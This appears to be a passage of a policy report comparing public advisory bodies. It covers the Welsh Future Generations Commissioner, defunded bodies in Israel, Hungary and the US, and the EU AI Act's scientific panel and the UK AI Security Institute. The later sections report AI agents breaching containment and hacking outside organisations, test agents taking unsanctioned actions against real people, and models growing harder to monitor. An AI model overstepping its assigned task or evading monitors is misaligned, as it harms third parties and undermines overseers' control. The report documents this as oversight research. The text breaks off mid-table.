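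The difficulty is probably manageable, though. Years earlier, the government and the Commissioner's office had agreed a definition that sorts prevention into tiers, but nobody used it until Walker's team tried it with the finance directors of several public bodies. Walker told the committee that it works in health boards, councils and national bodies. One council is now considering targets for how much each department spends on prevention. By July 2026 the team was mapping preventive spending with five bodies, and 32 had committed to do the same.

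The government accepted that prevention should be a core objective in its plans, and accepted in principle that public bodies should map what they spend on it. It refused only to protect that spending. Walker made more progress by working with individual finance directors than by asking ministers for a national rule. But these arrangements are voluntary, so a council under pressure can drop its target at the next budget.

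### What the office has said about AI

Walker's strategy for 2023 to 2030, *Cymru Can*, has five missions and some cross-cutting "areas of focus", one of which is AI and digital technology. Knowledge Hub's *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024) summarises the strategy's view that AI could improve health care, transport and education, but that Wales should adopt it in ways that support human rights and fairness. According to the strategy, almost one in five people in Wales lack basic digital skills, the highest share in any UK region, and automation puts younger people and women at greater risk.

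The *Future Generations Report 2025* devotes one of its roughly 140 pages and one of its 50 recommendations to AI. It finds the Welsh public sector "not adequately prepared to harness the benefits and manage the risks" of AI. The benefits it mentions include better prediction of extreme weather. The risks are loss of privacy, carbon emissions from data centres, and discrimination against disabled people and ethnic minorities. Its most useful finding is that public bodies had not included AI in their well-being objectives. The office was well placed to notice this because it had analysed 238 objectives and 2,155 planned steps in 2024–25.

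The recommendation, number 33, was that the Welsh Government set up a commission to examine how AI would affect public services, workforce planning and digital infrastructure, and to set a national direction for using it responsibly. The government labelled this "not applicable", saying it already had a Strategic AI Advisory Group and had helped to write ethical guidelines for the public sector. That does not really answer the recommendation, because guidelines on using AI properly do not establish how many staff a council will need in ten years, which is the kind of question the commission would examine.

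The Commissioner's office did not press the point. Heledd Morgan, one of Walker's directors, told the Senedd committee in February 2026 that the office had recommended a specific resource for AI within the Welsh Government, and that ministers had since provided one by creating an Office for Artificial Intelligence. The Commissioner's office belongs to a group of public sector leaders that advises on AI, and is trying to shape the guidance the new office will issue. Walker has also helped with an online course on AI for public servants. This work is useful, but an office inside government differs from a commission that examines what government is doing.

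Morgan said AI had received less attention than food, another area of focus, because the office has limited capacity, other organisations were already working on AI, and there was "real energy and willingness in the system" to deal with food. Food had its own chapter in both the 2025 report and the previous year's annual report, while AI had one in neither. The Commissioner's July 2026 briefing for the new government, *Cymru Can*, which shares its name with the strategy, mentions AI only in a bracketed description of Walker's priorities. The briefing concerns the act itself and belongs to a series arranged by ministerial portfolio, so AI may get more space elsewhere. But the Commissioner's summary of the work of 2025–26, *A year of impact powering change*, does not mention AI.

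Like the WRR, the Commissioner has the right to choose its subjects and has mostly chosen ones other than AI. Focusing on areas where public bodies are already willing to act is sensible for a small team that wants results, because its effort goes furthest there. This approach works less well for advanced AI, however, because an adviser who follows existing enthusiasm will be late to address problems that few people in the public sector are worried about yet.

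### Public services or advanced AI?

All of the office's recommendations on AI concern its use in public services and how that use affects staff, citizens and the environment. The office has not addressed advanced AI, the loss of human control over it, or the possibility that it will develop much faster than public bodies can adapt. This gap is surprising for an official guardian of future generations, who would have to live with any irreversible mistake.

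The limits of Welsh power partly explain this. The Senedd can make laws on any subject not reserved to the UK Parliament. The list of reserved matters does not name AI, but it includes national security, data protection, competition, product safety and most employment law. Rules for the companies that develop advanced models would therefore come mainly from London, where the AI Security Institute is also based. Wales controls health, education, local government and planning, so it can decide how hospitals and schools use AI, what people learn about it and where developers may build data centres.

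The Welsh Government's policy has a similar scope. The foreword to its *AI Plan for Wales* emphasises economic growth, better public services in Welsh and English, and skills. The UK government still makes some of the largest decisions. For example, it announced an "AI Growth Zone" in South Wales, with a potential £10 billion of investment from companies including Microsoft, according to the Welsh Government's *AI plan for Wales integrated impact assessment*.

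Devolution explains why Walker has not proposed safety rules for AI developers, but it does not prevent him from discussing the risks. The 2025 report criticises the UK government's economic strategy and calls on it to spend more on public services, and the office helped shape a United Nations declaration on future generations. Walker could comment on AI safety in the same way. The Welsh Government could also use its existing powers to prepare for some effects of advanced AI, such as rapid automation of office work in councils or a fault in a model that many hospitals used. The kind of commission Walker recommended could have examined both.

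A section 20 review would be the most forceful way to raise the subject, because public bodies would have to follow its recommendations or explain why not. Walker told the committee that the next review would examine a policy area, whereas earlier ones had examined processes, and that he would announce the topic after the election. He described it as a big topic on which the office already receives many letters from the public and requests for help from public bodies, a description that does not point specifically to AI.

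### Has the office changed anything?

The most independent evidence comes from the Auditor General, who published a study of the act on the same day as the Commissioner's 2025 report. The Auditor General found good examples but concluded that the act was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended", as the BBC reported. Some public bodies had given the act little or no explicit consideration, and the Auditor General singled out the health system. According to the Commissioner's report, the study also found that the act had become more prominent over ten years, but that public bodies still had much to do to apply it to workforce, property and financial planning. A long-term law should matter most in these areas, because decisions there commit staff and money for years.

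The Welsh Government's assessment was far more favourable. In a written answer published on 12 March 2026, Hutt cited "strong evidence" that the Commissioner had a positive influence on public sector decisions (Senedd, 2026). This praise is weak evidence on its own, because the government funded the office, belonged to a party that had passed the act, and was about to face an election. Hutt's examples are more persuasive. Hutt said that Howe's review of the Welsh Government had led directly to an internal improvement plan, and that the Commissioner's work had been a leading factor in creating a new legal duty on public procurement in 2023. By May 2024 the government had completed 18 of the plan's 50 actions, had made 15 part of its routine work, and was still working on 17.

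Both examples come from formal reviews. A review examines one body or process in depth, and its recipient must follow the recommendations or explain why it won't, whereas the Future Generations Report makes 50 requests across the whole public sector. The government answered that report vaguely but made countable progress on the review, which suggests that a narrow inquiry with a binding duty to respond works better. However, two reviews are weak evidence, and governments usually find it easier to change their procedures than their budgets.

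The Commissioner also reports results from the 2025 recommendations. All 13 local boards are working on climate risk assessments, compared with about half before the report. The number of public bodies accredited for paying the Real Living Wage, a voluntary rate based on living costs, rose by 38%, which is about five more than the original 13 of 56. Some of the bodies might have acted anyway, but these before-and-after comparisons measure what public bodies did, which makes them more informative than the office's counts of its own activity. Walker told the committee that the office had provided advice and support 825 times in the first three quarters of 2025–26, but the summary for the full year gives 492 occasions of "expert advice", presumably because the two figures count different things.

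Walker told the BBC in 2025 that he had been "frustrated at progress" under the act. In February 2026 he told the Senedd committee that government budgets had frustrated both him and Howe most. Ministers say they apply the five ways of working when they set a budget, but they do not always show him how, and he cannot see what difference it makes. He sees some improvement each year, but not the substantial change he wants. His criticism matters because the act was intended to change spending decisions, and it agrees with what the Auditor General found.

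He has also asked the Senedd to create a Committee for the Future, an idea he set out in the Institute of Welsh Affairs' *A Senedd that works for Future Generations* (2026).

The May 2026 election brought in a new government under Rhun ap Iorwerth of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. The party had promised in its manifesto to review the act and to work with the Commissioner so that it "delivers meaningful, measurable change". There are early signs that some of the recommendations survived the change of government. In March, Hutt had listed a national food plan and a Culture Bill among the matters to consider for the future. By the summer, the Commissioner was reporting that the government had committed to produce a national food strategy and to explore a new Culture Act.

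If the new government carries these out, that will be better evidence of influence than any of the acceptances in March, because one government will have acted on advice that another had put off. Even then, Plaid Cymru may have wanted the same policies for its own reasons. Walker planned to request a fresh response to all the recommendations by 1 November 2026, which would give the new ministers a chance to answer the one on AI differently. The government must also publish the next Future Trends Report by May 2027, and could use it to set out several possible paths for AI. The next Future Generations Report is due in 2029, four years after the last, a long interval for a technology that changes from month to month. In the meantime, the act lets Walker publish research or open a formal review whenever he chooses.

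## Bodies that were closed or lost their funding

The WRR, the CPB, the OBR and the Welsh Commissioner have all survived, so studying only them would make a founding act look like better protection than it is. Legislatures in Israel, Hungary and the United States created four comparable bodies by law and later closed them or left them with very few resources.

A parliament can abolish an advisory body by repealing its founding act, which members have to vote on openly. It can also defund the body, usually through one line in an annual budget bill that has to pass anyway. The act then stays in force, but the staff lose their jobs. Parliament can also merge the body into a larger one or leave its top post empty. A founding act makes repeal slow and visible, but it does little to prevent defunding or an empty post.

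### Israel's Commission for Future Generations

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created the commission in March 2001 by amending the law on its own procedures. The first commissioner was Shlomo Shoham, a judge who had been legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution committee.

The Knesset Commission for Future Generations described its powers in a paper that the World Future Council, a campaigning foundation, put online in 2016. The Knesset had to send the commissioner every bill, and he picked out those that mattered for future generations in any of twelve fields, including health, the economy and technology. Committee chairs then had to invite him to their debates and give him reasonable time to collect data and write an assessment. A summary of the assessment went to the full Knesset with the bill. He could also report on subjects he chose himself, and the responsible committee had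 to discuss the report.

He had a right to information from ministries, local authorities, state enterprises and every other body that the State Comptroller inspects. A minister could withhold material only if it endangered national security, foreign relations or public safety, or if another law forbade its release.

None of the four surviving bodies has a comparable role in the passage of a bill. Shoham used his role mostly on environmental issues, for example to promote a law protecting the Mediterranean coast. His most notable work was on pensions. Israel's pension funds had fallen into deficit because they misjudged future trends, and Shoham sat on the steering committee that drew up a new mandatory pension law.

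The commissioner also had good formal protections. Three Knesset members and three academics drew up a shortlist, from which the Speaker chose the commissioner with the House Committee's approval. The commissioner served a renewable five-year term, and the Speaker could dismiss them only on listed grounds. The commission had its own line in the Knesset's budget, but the law fixed neither the amount nor the number of staff.

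The commission closed in 2006. According to a 2013 paper by Teschner, quoted by FDSD, it closed because of its cost and because members of parliament felt it had "too much authority to interfere in their work". One member complained that it had gone beyond presenting facts and was deciding what was morally good and bad. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations* reports the World Future Council's view that the commission had an informal veto over legislation. The law gave it no veto, but a commissioner who needs time to study a bill can delay it, and a delay near the end of a parliamentary session may be enough to stop the bill from passing.

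The commission closed around the time a five-year term beginning in 2001 would have ended, which suggests that the Knesset simply didn't appoint a successor. The law made this easy, because the commissioner's term ended on schedule even if there was no replacement. If the law had kept the old commissioner in office until a new one started, the Knesset would have had to vote to repeal it to close the commission. It might well have done so, since the people who found the commission irritating also controlled its budget, its appointments and its founding law.

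### Two bodies in Hungary

Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations began with much broader support. The campaign group Protect the Future had lobbied for the post with President László Sólyom's backing, according to the research project CONVERGE. The commissioner's *Annual Report 2009* records that all five parties in parliament agreed on the legislation, which passed almost unanimously in November 2007. In May 2008 parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, a lawyer, for six years. By the end of that year he had about 40 staff.

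Fülöp was an ombudsman, so people could bring complaints to him, and FDSD notes that he could stop some harmful activities as well as criticise them. AJBH, the office that later absorbed his, says in *The Role of the Ombudsman* that ombudsmen since 2007 have repeatedly called on the state to fulfil its duty to provide proper legal guarantees. These calls continued after Fülöp's office lost its independence.

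In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution. The new constitution of 2011 (the Fundamental Law) and an accompanying act replaced four commissioners with a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights from January 2012, as the Library of the Hungarian Parliament explains in *The State Audit Office*. The guardian of future generations became one of the new commissioner's deputies. Fülöp left in August 2012, according to FDSD's *Interview with new trustee Dr. Sándor Fülöp* (2016), almost two years before the original term was due to end.

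The same constitution added a responsibility towards descendants and protection for the living conditions of future generations, even though parliament was demoting Fülöp, whose job was to defend those principles. His fixed term protected him only from dismissal, so it did not stop parliament from changing the post itself.

The Fiscal Council lost its independence sooner. Parliament created it in November 2008, when investors had stopped buying Hungarian government debt and the country needed help from the International Monetary Fund and the EU. The fullest account is in *Independent Fiscal Institutions* by Kopits (2011), the council's former chair and so an interested party.

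Hungary's Fiscal Council had three members, who served single nine-year terms, and its own staff of several dozen analysts, according to AP's *Head of Hungary's diluted Fiscal Council resigns*. Public institutions had to give it any data it needed, including confidential data, within two weeks. It estimated the cost of the budget and of any other bill that affected central government revenue or spending, but could not block them.

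The council was active from the start. During the debate on the 2010 budget, its staff selected about 300 of some 1,400 proposed amendments, estimated their cost in three days, and found that most broke a rule against measures that increase the deficit. It also objected when the Socialist government tried to stop reporting the losses of state-owned companies. The Socialists dropped the idea, but Fidesz later revived and passed it.

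Hostility between the council and the Fidesz government was not inevitable. In August 2010 the council reported that the year's deficit target of 3.8% of GDP was still achievable with strict control, according to D&T's *Fiscal Council* (2010). The conflict began in November over the next year's budget. Their growth forecasts for 2011 were fairly close, at 2.8% from the council and 3.0% from the government, the news agency MTI reported. But the council thought the government's projections for later years were grossly optimistic because they assumed too much growth from a new flat-rate income tax. It also criticised a lack of transparency over assets that the government was moving from private pension funds into the state scheme.

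A Fidesz member then proposed cutting almost all the council's funding. WordDisk's *Fiscal council of Hungary*, a weak source because it copies a Wikipedia article, reports a cut from 835 million forints (about $4 million) to 10 million. The government went further and had parliament change the law to disband the council's office and replace its members with an unpaid, part-time chair, the governor of the central bank and the head of the State Audit Office. The replaced members had served about two of the nine years they had expected to serve. The new council could give a general opinion on the budget, but had no staff to prepare forecasts or estimate the cost of other bills.

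Kopits doubts that any domestic rule would have saved the council, and argues that probably only minimum standards of independence in EU law could have stopped the government. Kopits compares the council with the governor of the central bank, whom the government also tried to remove. The European Central Bank objected that removing the governor would violate the Maastricht Treaty, but no comparable European rule protected fiscal councils at the time.

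### The US Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give members early warning of the benefits and harms of new technology. Many members felt outmatched by the experts working for the president. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) traces the OTA's history in detail, though its publisher, the Congressional Research Service, was one of the agencies that politicians proposed as a substitute for the OTA.

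Under the 1972 act, the chair of any congressional committee could request a study, either personally or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. OTA's governing board could also start one, and so could the director after consulting the board. The board consisted of twelve politicians, six from each house and equally divided between the parties, who appointed the director and could dismiss him early. The act allowed unsolicited studies, but in practice OTA worked mainly on request.

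Government departments had to give OTA the information it asked for, and its board could issue subpoenas. OTA set out options without recommending any, and produced about 750 reports and papers in just over two decades. Its 1995 budget was about $21 million. Congress capped its permanent staff at 143, but OTA reported around 200 people in the early 1990s, probably because it had begun to count contractors.

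OTA's best-known dispute concerned President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles. In 1984 OTA published a paper that cast doubt on whether the technology would work. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper and OTA refused, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the programme. Heritage generally praised OTA's quality control, but worried about papers that the board had neither requested nor reviewed. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on missile defence "both pernicious and distorted". An Associated Press headline that year called OTA a "nonpartisan player".

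Republicans took control of both houses of Congress in January 1995. The House did not formally appoint its members of OTA's board that year, and the subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget proposed to end OTA's funding. Its chair, Ron Packard, conceded that OTA had done a good job but said that other agencies could do the same work. Representative Amo Houghton tried to move OTA into the CRS with about two-thirds of its budget, but the final act did not include his plan. President Clinton vetoed the first budget bill for reasons unrelated to OTA, but an identical bill then became law. It provided $3.6 million for OTA's orderly closure, and the money ended in February 1996.

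Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The law still provides for a director, a board and an advisory council, and still requires departments to answer OTA's questions. These provisions have had no effect for three decades because Congress has not funded a staff. A guaranteed budget for several years would have delayed the closure and perhaps given anger time to subside, although Congress can also repeal such a guarantee.

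### Was unwelcome advice the reason?

Hungary's Fiscal Council is the best evidence that governments close bodies for giving unwelcome advice. The government left it alone for six months, then moved against it within weeks of its criticism of the budget. Kopits estimates that Hungary would save over €1 billion a year in interest if investors trusted it as much as its neighbours. The council could not have achieved that alone, but saving its budget of about $4 million was a weak reason to stop trying.

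But the change of government mattered at least as much. Fidesz was replacing or weakening many institutions that could check it, including some that had said nothing about the 2011 budget. Parliament restricted the Constitutional Court's power over fiscal matters after the court struck down a tax, and members loyal to the majority became president of the republic and head of the State Audit Office. The merger of the ombudsmen looks more like part of this pattern than a reaction to any particular finding by Fülöp. The government also thought existing watchdogs had been too lenient with the Socialists. In *The black holes of the 2010 budget* (2010), it complained that the institutions monitoring the budget had found the previous government's deficit target realistic, though it did not single out the Fiscal Council.

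The missile-defence paper does not explain the end of OTA nearly as well, because OTA outlived the dispute by eleven years and its inflation-adjusted budget did not peak until 1992. The dispute did lasting damage to OTA's reputation among Republicans. A 2004 article in *The New Atlantis*, which the CRS cites, described the belief that OTA was biased as the most significant reason for Republican opposition to reviving it. A body may survive one unwelcome report, but legislators remember the report when they next have the votes and a reason to cut spending.

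Members of Israel's Knesset seem to have disliked the commission's role in their debates more than any one piece of advice. But having fewer powers does not always protect advisers. OTA lost its funding even though it could not delay bills and did not make recommendations.

Cost was an official reason in Hungary and one of the reasons in Israel. In the United States, the new majority was trying to show that it would cut its own spending first. The Harvard Ash Center's *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024) calls the closure of OTA "a largely symbolic cost-savings effort". Symbolic savings are still a motive for closing small bodies with few supporters, because politicians risk little by cutting them.

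The argument that OTA duplicated other agencies' work looks weaker in hindsight. If it had, its closure should have left little to replace. Congress did turn to the National Academies, private non-profit scientific bodies, and the number of reports it requested from them rose from an average of about 22 in a two-year Congress to 59 in 1997–98. But by 2001–02 the number had returned to its usual level. The Senate appropriations committee had warned in 1995 that the CRS worked too differently from OTA to absorb it.

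Slowness was a fair criticism of OTA, but it probably does not explain why Congress closed it. OTA's larger studies could take 18 months or more and sometimes appeared after Congress had voted. The National Academies also took about 18 months on average, often after six to nine months of contract negotiations, and Congress kept using them. Hungary's Fiscal Council lost its staff even though it could assess hundreds of amendments in three days.

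A lack of allies explains more of OTA's closure. The Federation of American Scientists argues that OTA closed because too few members had ever used it. One reason for this was that ordinary members had no right to request a study. OTA's natural clients were committee chairs, and in the House these had all been Democrats since OTA began. When the majority changed, the people who knew OTA's work best lost their power to protect it.

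Broad support at the start did not protect either Hungarian body. Parliament created the future generations post almost unanimously and elected the members of the Fiscal Council unanimously. Those votes were easy for the parties because neither body had yet criticised anyone. By 2011 Sólyom, the commissioner's most powerful supporter, was no longer president.

### Attempts to revive the office

Because the 1972 act is still in force, Congress could restart OTA by funding it and appointing a board. In 2001 Representative Rush Holt introduced a bill to authorise $20 million a year for OTA, which attracted 87 cosponsors but did not pass. Between 2011 and 2018, Holt and then Mark Takano offered amendments to provide $2.5 million. The House rejected all of them, and the 2016 vote was 223 to 179. In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final budget did not include it.

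Meanwhile, part of OTA's work moved to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO published its first technology assessment, on using fingerprints and other biometrics at borders, in November 2002, seven years after Congress defunded OTA. By the end of 2019 it had published 16. Two of them were about AI, a general study in 2018 and one on machine learning in drug development in 2019. In 2019 GAO also created a dedicated science and technology team and planned to expand it from 49 people to as many as 140. That would nearly match OTA's old limit on permanent staff, so much of the saving from defunding OTA would have been temporary.

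GAO's team is a partial replacement that also audits federal science programmes and writes guidance on managing them. As of 2020, Congress had given GAO no specific statutory authority for technology assessments and directed the work mainly through reports attached to budget bills. In one such report in 2004, Senate appropriators told GAO to undertake only assessments that leaders of both houses supported, which made it harder to start studies of subjects that politicians had overlooked.

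GAO's growth also weakened the case for bringing OTA back. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked to study the question, recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and adding a small advisory office. It said it did not assess reviving OTA because Congress had spent nearly two decades building up GAO instead. One member of its panel, Michael McCord, doubted whether a revived office could keep its support when Congress had declined to fund one for 25 years.

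In the latest attempt, in late October 2026, Takano, a Democrat, introduced a bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte and three other Democrats to turn OTA into a Congressional Office of Technology. According to Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, the office would cover emerging trends "of national importance" and coordinate with GAO and the CRS to avoid duplication. It would have to answer questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists and engineers from universities or industry for up to a year. The bill specifies no funding, and Congress had only about two months left to pass it.

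The sponsors have clearly learned from complaints about speed. Quick answers would also give more members a reason to defend the office, much as the CPB's costings give Dutch parties a reason to leave it alone. But an office that must answer every question within two weeks will struggle to find time for subjects that nobody has raised. If its budget is closer to the $6 million of 2019 than to OTA's $21 million, long studies will probably suffer first.

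### Law, money and allies

All four bodies had a statute, and three had fixed terms meant to protect their leaders. These protections mostly affected how a parliament got rid of the body. Hungary had to rewrite its laws, which was easy with a two-thirds majority. Congress could defund OTA without changing its statute, and the Knesset probably only had to wait.

Secure funding would have blocked the easiest way to shut these bodies down. It would have helped OTA most, because its opponents wanted a quick saving and might not have fought separately to repeal its founding law. Hungary's government was determined enough to change the law as well, so a protected budget would have given the Fiscal Council a few more months at best. The Treasury's promise of a three-year budget for the OBR offers a similar kind of delay.

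Four cases cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that legal protection and funding only delay a body's closure, and that it survives only if people with power use the delay to defend it. Its defenders need to come from more than one party, because a body is most at risk soon after a change of government. In Hungary, even allies in the opposition could not protect the bodies from a majority large enough to change the constitution. The governor of the central bank, protected by a treaty and a European institution outside the government's control, was the only official there whom the government wanted to remove but could not.

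## Bodies that already advise on AI, and what they may say unasked

Governments already get expert advice on advanced AI from several bodies, most of them set up since 2023. The EU's scientific panel has the firmest legal basis because EU legislation provides for it. No national government could abolish it the way Hungary's government disbanded the office of its Fiscal Council. The UK's AI Security Institute knows far more about the models but was not set up by statute. The *International AI Safety Report* also covers the subject, as do publications from the UK's Government Office for Science and a United Nations panel.

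### The EU scientific panel and its alerts

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Article 68 of the Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel helps develop methods for testing models, advises on which ones pose systemic risk, and supports national authorities that ask for help. It has no standing duty to report.

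The panel's main way of raising a subject unasked is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. Under the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others with equivalent capabilities or impact. Companies with models in this category have extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

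"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, which suits a technology whose harms may become clear only when it is too late to prevent them. But both grounds concern individual models, so neither would cover a fall in demand for office workers across Europe caused by dozens of models together, or a warning about what models might be able to do in 2030.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Members can decide at any time to prepare an alert on their own initiative. Sending it requires a simple majority of the whole panel, currently 31 of 60 members. The alert must state the facts and the reasons for concern, and give a point of contact at the company. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, which include demanding documents, evaluating the model and requesting changes. If the Office asks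 for more information, the two weeks start when it receives that information. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert.

The Commission must therefore decide quickly, but it need not act. *Recital 163*, in the Act's preamble, says that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but under Article 90, which is binding, the Commission merely "may" use its powers. The AI Office must give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for information about a company, but the regulation does not require reasons for closing an alert. The Commission's two-week deadline is far shorter than the three months that ministers have under the Dutch Framework Act, but those ministers must send parliament a position.

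The public might never learn of an alert. The regulation lists what the panel's secretariat must publish, including the panel's opinions and recommendations, unless they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. The list does not mention alerts, and other parts of the regulation treat them separately, though the list arguably covers them because the Act counts alerting among the panel's tasks. Members send alerts through a secure channel and sign a declaration of confidentiality, so a member who publicised the details of a rejected alert could face dismissal. A hearing with outside parties is a more open option. The chair may ask for one if three members request it, and its conclusions must be public.

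### Who controls the panel's work

The panel has a way to get company information that the Dutch, British and Welsh bodies lack. If at least a third of the panel agrees, the member in charge of a task, called the rapporteur, can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request documents from a provider. The Office weighs the request against the company's interest in protecting its secrets, and can refuse. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task see the documents.

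This works less well for alerts that members start themselves. Only a rapporteur can ask for documents, and the Commission or the secretariat appoints the rapporteur, so these members may have nobody entitled to request the evidence they need. They can include information they gathered themselves, but a risk that outsiders can document is more likely to be known already.

The payment rules also discourage unsolicited advice. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members prepare their own alerts unpaid. Most of the experts work in academia and have other demands on their time.

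The Commission also chooses the members. It took applications from June to September 2025 and appointed 60 experts, the legal maximum, on 1 June 2026. At least four-fifths must be nationals of an EU country or another country in the European Economic Area, and no more than three may come from any one of these countries. According to the Commission's list, eleven members are from elsewhere, including Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, but under the regulation the Commission appoints both.

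Panel members serve two-year terms, compared with five years at the WRR and the OBR. The Commission can dismiss them only for reasons such as a conflict of interest or a breach of confidentiality, but it can decline to renew them without giving a reason. The AI Office helps to run the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Office is also the panel's client and paymaster, and it decides what happens to the panel's alerts. These arrangements give a cautious expert several reasons not to speak plainly, though they don't prevent it.

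### The panel's first six months

The panel began work in the summer of 2026. AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside organisations, and the AI Office could enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests to companies three weeks later.

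On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked the companies about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission wanted information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

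The Commission had not announced any qualified alert by early December 2026. This suggests that the panel sent none but does not prove it, since the Commission may not have to publish alerts. An alert would have had little purpose that autumn, because the AI Office was already investigating. The panel's power to send alerts matters more when the Office is reluctant to act, for instance because it fears a trade dispute with the United States.

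At the November meeting, the AI Office invited panel members to suggest topics for future work, "for discussion with the AI Office". The panel was still deciding the scope of its first projects, on subjects including cyber risk, manipulation and loss of control. So far the panel has mostly improved the Office's own inquiries, which is valuable but is still advice that the Office wanted.

Those inquiries may also run into a gap in the law. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape a company's testing environment. If it doesn't, the Commission could lack the power to intervene when the panel warns of such a model.

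The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies also advises the Commission and has a wider remit. It makes policy recommendations and can work on request or on its own initiative. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published in November 2026, covers safety, security and human agency. The group can raise the broad questions that alerts exclude, but the Commission does not have to answer it within two weeks.

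### The AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models, often before companies release them. It is part of a ministry and has no statute, though there are plans to give it one. In December its website still listed it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By then the government had formed a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which jointly issued the AI minister's October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

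Ministers can therefore redefine the AI Security Institute's remit without a vote, whereas a Chancellor would need an act of Parliament to change the OBR's main duty. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced at a conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

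Companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily. It had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to a written answer to Parliament by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but warns that the institute relies on goodwill and that its access has been under threat. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, has called for a regulator that could compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British policy.

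The EU can legally demand information, but its panel has to go through the AI Office to get it. The institute's staff can work directly with an unreleased model, but only while the company allows it. The institute needs no permission to test models with freely downloadable weights. It used this freedom to compare open and closed models on cyberattack skills, and found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025.

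No law gives the institute a right to publish. Ministers could hold back a report, and companies that lend it a model can presumably attach conditions. In practice it publishes a great deal, including material that both ministers and companies probably found unwelcome.

A good example is the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026). Companies commonly check an AI agent by having a second model review its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it plans them. The institute had warned in May 2026 that this oversight was likely to erode. It then tracked the properties that make models easy to monitor while testing new models before release. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected.

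Monitorability is one of the institute's research priorities, and nothing in the report suggests that it was written to answer a minister's question. The institute gave its warning while companies could still change how they train and monitor models. The subject fits the institute's old name better than its new one, which suggests that the renaming did not narrow the institute's work much.

The institute has also been open about its own mistakes, probably more so than a directorate under tight ministerial control would have been. In August 2026 it reported that agents in its cyber tests had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 test runs, with no resulting harm identified. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and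 tightened its controls on internet access (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

Ministers use the AI Security Institute's findings. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament in September, cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. But the government has no duty to answer the institute's reports. On 30 November the Prime Minister's office published a letter dated the day before from the institute to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (AI Security Institute, 2026). This shows that the institute can reach the prime minister quickly, but his office decided to publish the letter.

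The institute's relationship with Parliament is even looser. In September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for confirmation. The director of the Dutch CPB wanted the law to state that the bureau decides for itself whether to attend parliamentary hearings. The institute could also use a statutory rule on attendance, but perhaps one that requires it to attend.

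### AI Scenarios 2030

The Government Office for Science, which supports the UK's chief scientific adviser, takes a longer view. It produced the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) with the AI Security Institute and the science department, and published it on 15 June 2026. The five scenarios differ first in how capable AI becomes by 2030:

| Scenario | AI's abilities in 2030 | What happens |
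|---|---|---|
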